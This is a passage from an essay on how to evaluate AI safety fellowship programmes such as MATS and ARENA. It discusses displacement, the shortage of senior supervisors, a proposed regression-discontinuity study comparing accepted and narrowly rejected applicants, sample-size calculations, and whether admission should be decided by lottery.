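A larger problem is that the survey starts from people who are already in the field or close to it. It can show which influences they remember, and it is strong evidence that outside efforts sometimes affect careers. But it leaves out everyone who took part in a programme and then did something else. If the university groups behind those 82 answers had reached 1,000 students, their success rate would be 20 times higher than if they had reached 20,000 (both numbers are invented), but the survey results would be the same.

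People may also name a programme as an influence even if they would have done the same work without it. Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that a grant and a fellowship had jump-started his career, but that he would probably have ended up in AI governance regardless. By his account, they accelerated his entry into the field. Kidd ranked seven influences on his own path, with his university's effective altruism group first and the MATS research phase last. He ranked his rejected application to the Center on Long-Term Risk sixth.

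### Is the field short of junior researchers?

Displacement would raise Arb's cost per new researcher. If it cancelled out half of the conversions, $12,000 to $30,000 would become $24,000 to $60,000.

Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) draws together what organisations have published about hiring. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026. She thinks the field has plenty of ways to produce junior researchers but is short of senior researchers who could supervise them and of people who can run organisations. In her view, extra programmes would still do a lot of good if they brought in more senior people or filled specific gaps. She had been in the field for only four months and relies heavily on material from MATS and Coefficient Giving, so her review is not fully independent evidence.

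Employers describe the same shortage. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said that many talented juniors were arriving but that organisations couldn't absorb them, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few people well. Organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision, and prefer those who have worked with a trusted colleague. The interviewees also expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it. MATS deserves some credit for publishing findings that are awkward for a programme that trains researchers.

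These interviews make heavy displacement likely for ordinary junior posts, where supervision limits the number of places. But very selective employers may leave a post empty when nobody is good enough, and in that case a fellowship that brings someone up to their standard adds a researcher. Żurek reports that generalist openings often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the requirements, so someone trained to fill one of those jobs would displace hardly anybody.

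Displacement works differently for researchers who live on grants. Arb first compared a new researcher's project with the next best one a funder could support. A reader pointed out that the newcomer would displace the weakest project that would otherwise have been funded, and Arb agreed. If projects near the funding bar are poor, the field loses little when a strong newcomer displaces one.

More money would lower the bar and make room for more people, but it would not provide more supervision. EA Funds, which launched a new AI fund in August 2026, expects donations to grow enormously. It thinks the field already has plenty of ways to find and develop people but too few organisations to employ them. EA Funds is raising money to start such organisations, so it has an interest in making this argument. If it is right, though, the field gains most from graduates who found organisations and can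 supervise the people they hire.

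## Comparing accepted applicants with those narrowly rejected

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no ties to the programmes, audited what 17 of them publish about their results, including MATS, ARENA, AI Safety Camp, SPAR and BlueDot. None reported a comparison group. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. But she wrote that all 17 reject most of their applicants, score them numerically and keep their contact details, so they already have most of what they need to compare accepted applicants with those narrowly rejected.

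She also thought that the best-funded organisations shared the fewest details. Kidd replied that MATS is the best funded and tries to publish a lot, and that AI Safety Camp commissioned its outside assessment because its fundraising was going badly. He may well be right about the camp, but that would help explain the pattern she described, since a programme with secure funding has little reason to pay for an assessment that might embarrass it.

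Kidd added that Coefficient Giving had made several highly detailed analyses of MATS's impact, none of them public. They may be very good, but outsiders can't tell whether any includes a comparison group, and a funder choosing between grants might not think it needed one. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be even better, but said that few people know enough about AI safety strategy to do such work. A near-miss study requires less of that knowledge, because the evaluator has to decide what counts as a safety job, which is much easier than deciding whose research will matter.

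### A near-miss study, step by step

Thomas-Walters proposed a study of past applicants. With some additions from the discussion under her audit, it would go like this:

1. Fix the outcome and the method of analysis, and publish both with a date before anyone sees the data. Her main outcome is full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second one.
2. Settle consent. People gave their details in order to apply, so the programme needs either their fresh consent or a documented legal case for using the data in research. No individual should be identifiable in the results.
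3. Pull the application scores and decisions from past rounds.
4. Look up what everyone is doing now, using LinkedIn, staff pages and publications. The people who code the outcomes shouldn't know who got in.
5. Compare the two groups around the cutoff.

As one reader pointed out, a programme could run the whole analysis privately and publish it only if it liked the results. The first step, registering the study in advance, makes this harder to do unnoticed.

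Needing to ask applicants for consent could reintroduce the response-rate problem, because rejected applicants who have left the field will probably be the least likely to reply. Thomas-Walters suggests that programmes add a consent checkbox to future application forms, which would solve this for later rounds.

Blind coding is also difficult, because a LinkedIn profile that lists a MATS fellowship reveals that the applicant was accepted. One person could remove the fellowship from each record before another judges it. A harder problem is that fellows may be easier to find. Someone who has spent a summer in the field has more reason to advertise their safety work than someone who does the same work for a company that never mentions it. An evaluator who misses the second person will overstate the programme's effect. One reader suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to say what they are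 doing now, which would help fill these gaps.

The same study could test Kidd's claim that MATS speeds up careers if the evaluator also recorded when each person first got a safety job.

### The jump at the cutoff

The simplest version of step 5 takes the success rate of applicants who were narrowly admitted and subtracts the success rate of those who were narrowly rejected. This slightly favours the programme, because the admitted applicants scored higher and may have been a little better to begin with.

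A regression discontinuity design tries to remove that advantage. The evaluator plots outcomes against application scores, fits one line to the people below the cutoff and another to those above it, and measures the gap between the lines where they meet the cutoff. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 65% of those admitted and 42% of near-misses end up in the field, but success rises with score on both sides, and the lines reach the cutoff at 60% and 45%. The estimated effect is then 15 percentage points, and the other 8 points of the raw gap reflect who the applicants were. In the notation used for the single applicant,

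effect at the cutoff = average of Y(with) − Y(without) among people whose score equals the cutoff

The key assumption in *The Regression Discontinuity Design* (2019) is continuity. The averages of Y(with) and Y(without) must both change smoothly as the score passes the cutoff, so that participation in the programme is the only thing that changes abruptly there.

Staff can break this assumption without meaning to. If interviewers raise the scores of applicants they like who are half a point short, those favourites will end up just above the cutoff instead of just below it. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) describes software that tests whether scores bunch suspiciously on one side of the cutoff.

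Noise in the scores can help an evaluator compare applicants near the cutoff. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior safety researchers on a ten-point scale. The later ratings differed from the first ones by 0.05 on average, but with a standard deviation of 1.37, so individual ratings moved a lot. If a panel can't reliably tell a 7.1 from a 6.9, the choice between those two applicants is close to random, which is what an evaluator wants. But panels sometimes use the same scale for different things, so an evaluator should compare people only with others whom the same panel scored in the same round.

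Some programmes have no quota to fill. A reader who had worked with ML4Good said it may admit only the 15 applicants who pass an absolute bar, though it would have taken 25 if 25 had passed. The comparison still works in that case because it only requires applicants just above and just below the bar to be similar, and he expected little difference between the 15th and the 16th.

### A precedent from Dutch science

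Economists and sociologists have used this design to study competitive grants, which resemble fellowships in that a panel ranks young researchers and supports the top ones. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compares the lowest-ranked winners of a €250,000 early-career grant in the Netherlands with the highest-ranked rejected applicants. Everyone ranked above a strict cutoff received the grant.

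| Later outcome | Just below the cutoff | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years the narrow winners also collected about €180,000 more in later funding than those narrowly rejected. No other pair of neighbouring ranks differed in this way, which is good evidence that the winners weren't simply better scientists.

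But Bol and colleagues found no jump at the cutoff in publications, citations or a combined measure of the two, so the grant advanced careers without visibly improving the research. A British study of medical researchers, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, had a similar overall result, although women who won grants gained in citations and influence.

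A fellowship's name could do the same for its alumni, and much of the gap in jobs would then come from alumni displacing other candidates. That is a reason to include publications as an outcome and to ask hiring managers, as Thomas-Walters suggests, whom they would otherwise have chosen.

### How many applicants it takes

Suppose that 60% of fellows and 45% of near-misses are working in the field after 18 months. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level, a simple comparison needs

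7.85 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² ≈ 170

people in each group, where 7.85 is a constant that follows from the 80% and the 5%.

A discontinuity design needs many more applicants than a randomised trial, because it has to separate the effect of admission from the effect of having a higher score, and applicants with higher scores are the ones admitted. David McKenzie's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations*, published by the World Bank, shows that the sample has to be 2.75 to 4 times as large if the evaluator can use every applicant and straight lines fit the data. Usually the evaluator has to discard applicants far from the cutoff. Deke and Dragoset's *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* found that this raised the multiple to between 9 and 17 in four education studies.

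| Design | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 170 |
| Discontinuity, using all applicants | 470 to 680 |
| Discontinuity, using only those near the cutoff | 1,500 to 2,900 |

ARENA takes about 30 people a round. Comparing them with 30 narrowly rejected applicants would reliably detect only a very large effect, such as 78% of participants achieving an outcome against 45% of those rejected. MATS made 126 offers in summer 2026 and put 63 people on a waiting list, according to an unsigned analysis of MATS selection data. A comparison of those two groups would have about an even chance of detecting a true gap of 15 percentage points. If the observed gap were 15 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to 30.

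If a study this small found no effect, that would be weak evidence that the programme doesn't work. One of Thomas-Walters's readers worried that people would take it as strong evidence, and the best way to prevent this is to publish the full interval estimate. Two rounds the size of MATS's would raise the chance of detecting an effect to nearly 80%, so MATS could run the simple comparison alone.

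MATS would be hard to evaluate with a true discontinuity design, and not only because of its size. Its *Summer 2026* page compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors. Mentors rank their own applicants, so the final stage has dozens of cutoffs and no common score. An earlier stage did have a common score, but only 107 of the 638 people who passed it in the largest track received offers. Passing therefore raised the chance of an offer from zero to 17% on average, and probably by less for those who only just passed. Detecting an effect diluted to 17% of its size takes about 35 times as many people. The waiting list offers a better comparison. Some people on it may have been admitted later when others declined, so the evaluator should group people by the original decision and record what happened afterwards.

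Most other programmes would do better to pool their data. Żurek's estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing technical fellowships in 2026 suggests that the field now admits enough people each year for even the more demanding design, if enough programmes took part. The evaluator would measure each applicant's distance from their own programme's cutoff and combine the results. This would give an average effect for the field, so a funder couldn't use it to judge whether ARENA does more good than SPAR. Some people would also appear more than once, since about a fifth of the alumni in Clay's data had done more than one fellowship, and a person whom MATS rejected and SPAR accepted would count as both accepted and rejected.

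### What rejected applicants do next

About 26% of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is a first-person account by an applicant who was rejected by the Astra Fellowship, OpenAI's safety fellowship and eight of the nine MATS research groups they applied to, but accepted by the ninth. Before that, they had been about to start a master's degree in machine learning, which they saw as a slower way into the field. An evaluator who studied Astra's near-misses would count this person's later career as an example of what happens without a fellowship, even though MATS had accepted them.

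Organisations encourage rejected applicants to keep pursuing AI safety, for good reasons. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) examines rejection letters from 20 organisations. Nearly all invite people to reapply, and almost half of the letters recommend BlueDot. One applicant who reached the third round at MATS received long, personal feedback on their test, and the Horizon Career Accelerator invites its best rejected applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington. The more a programme helps the applicants it narrowly rejects, the smaller its measured effect will be, because they are the comparison group.

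If 30% of near-misses went on to an equally good fellowship (an invented figure), a true effect of 15 points would appear as a difference of only 10.5 points, and a study would need about twice as many people to detect it. The smaller figure would be the right one for a funder considering a single grant, but it would understate the effect of fellowships in general.

Rejection can also bias the comparison the other way. A fellowship that discouraged the people it rejected would look effective in a near-miss study even if it did nothing for those it accepted. The same review of letters warns that rejection may drive people out of AI safety, and a university effective altruism group, in *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, suspected that the people it turned down were less likely to want to get involved. The Dutch figures suggest that the effect can be large. Near-misses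 there won the mid-career grant a quarter of the times they applied for it. If they had applied as often as the narrow winners, with the same success rate, about 15% of them would have won instead of 10%, closing roughly a third of the gap with the narrow winners.

But rejection doesn't always discourage applicants. *Early-career setback and future career impact* reports that American scientists who narrowly missed a grant from the National Institutes of Health later outperformed the narrow winners, despite each receiving $290,000 less in NIH funding over the first five years. This may partly be because the least determined gave up, so those who remained were a stronger group. Nobody knows which pattern AI safety applicants follow. Asking rejected applicants whether they applied elsewhere, and if not, why not, would be an easy way to start finding out.

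### The top few fellows

The reader who had worked with ML4Good had a more basic objection. He wrote that programmes run mostly for the sake of a few people, and guessed that the top three of 15 participants often have more impact than the other 12 combined. A cutoff study compares the 15th-ranked applicant with the 16th, so it includes no rejected applicants comparable to the top three.

*A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications* (2023) distinguishes the effect at the cutoff from the average effect on everyone treated, which a regression discontinuity design generally can't estimate. Thomas-Walters also accepted this limit, but replied that the most impressive applicants are the most likely to have entered the field without help, so the programme's share of their impact may be low even though that impact is high. She added that a funder deciding whether to pay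 for 70 places instead of 60 needs to know the effect at the margin anyway.

Her second point is right, and it applies to many real funding decisions. The first is plausible but doesn't settle the matter, because a small change to a very productive career can outweigh a large change to an ordinary one. Suppose a star produces 100 times as much as the marginal fellow. If the programme raises the star's chance of entering the field by 2 percentage points and the marginal fellow's by 30, it still gains nearly seven times as much from the star. Founders are a real example, given Hobbhahn's statement that Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS.

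The objection matters more if organisers can spot the stars in advance. The ML4Good reader thought they could. He had never seen anyone from the lowest-rated tenth of those admitted end up among the best tenth. But of the 60 junior researchers in the ratings above, the two who did best had started out as "somewhat above average" and "below average". If that is typical, some future stars sit close to the cutoff, and a cutoff study would include them. Any one sample would contain very few of them, though, so the result could depend on whether two or three happened to fall on one side of the cutoff.

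An evaluator might learn more about a programme's effect on the strongest applicants by following people who won a place but couldn't take it up. The review of rejection letters mentions people who can't attend because of visas, location or timing, and some of them will have been among the strongest applicants. Few accepted applicants would be in this position, particularly at MATS, which can usually offer a place in London to someone who can't get an American visa. Visa trouble also makes it harder to take a job in Berkeley later, so the comparison would overstate the programme's effect.

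### Drawing lots

A lottery would remove most of these doubts about whether the two groups are comparable. One reader with a background in global health suggested that MATS randomise a single round among its best applicants, tell everyone in advance, and follow both groups for three to five years. He admitted that this would be hard on the strongest applicants who lost. Another reader thought a lottery could be fair if the ranking of the top candidates is mostly noise, and proposed giving those who lost a certificate saying they had qualified. Both groups would then share part of the same credential, so more of any remaining difference between them would be due to the training. Losing a draw may also discourage people less than being judged not good enough.

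Kidd wasn't persuaded. He wrote that mentors choose the fellows, and that MATS needs these volunteer mentors more than they need MATS. The best mentors want only the best applicants, and MATS can't make them accept anyone else. He thinks so few years are left that every cohort matters, and that a slightly worse one could do lasting damage by wasting the top mentors' time. The results would also come slowly, because alumni usually do their most valuable work (founding organisations, leading teams, publishing research that shapes the field) 6 to 18 months after the programme.

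The point about mentors is the strongest of these, but it rules out less than Kidd suggests. In the summer 2026 round, mentors ranked 189 people they would have been willing to take, and 126 of them got offers. MATS could have drawn lots among people whom a mentor rated about equally, without making any mentor work with someone they didn't want. But such a lottery would mostly involve applicants near the margin, so it would be no better than a cutoff study at measuring the effect on stars. To measure that, MATS would have to randomly reject some mentors' first choices, which the mentors would refuse to accept.

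Kidd also doubted that the answer would change much, since the alternatives to fellowships, such as academic grants, already have plenty of money. That conclusion seems hasty. Thomas-Walters puts total spending on AI safety talent programmes at $70 million or more, and a programme that learned it was speeding up careers but bringing almost nobody new into the field would have good reason to recruit different people.

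She replied that urgency favours the retrospective study. It involves no randomisation, doesn't require mentors to take fellows they didn't choose and makes no cohort worse. It could also give results sooner, because anyone who applied to MATS for winter 2023-24 passed the 18-month mark in 2025 and an evaluator could look up their careers now. A lottery held in 2027 would give no results on the same outcome until mid-2028 at the earliest.

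Kidd hasn't said whether MATS's updated impact analysis will include rejected applicants. ML4Good's plan to follow a comparison group for its next cohort appears to be the closest any programme has come to starting such a study. A typical round has about 15 people, so ML4Good will need several rounds, or partners, before the results can show much.
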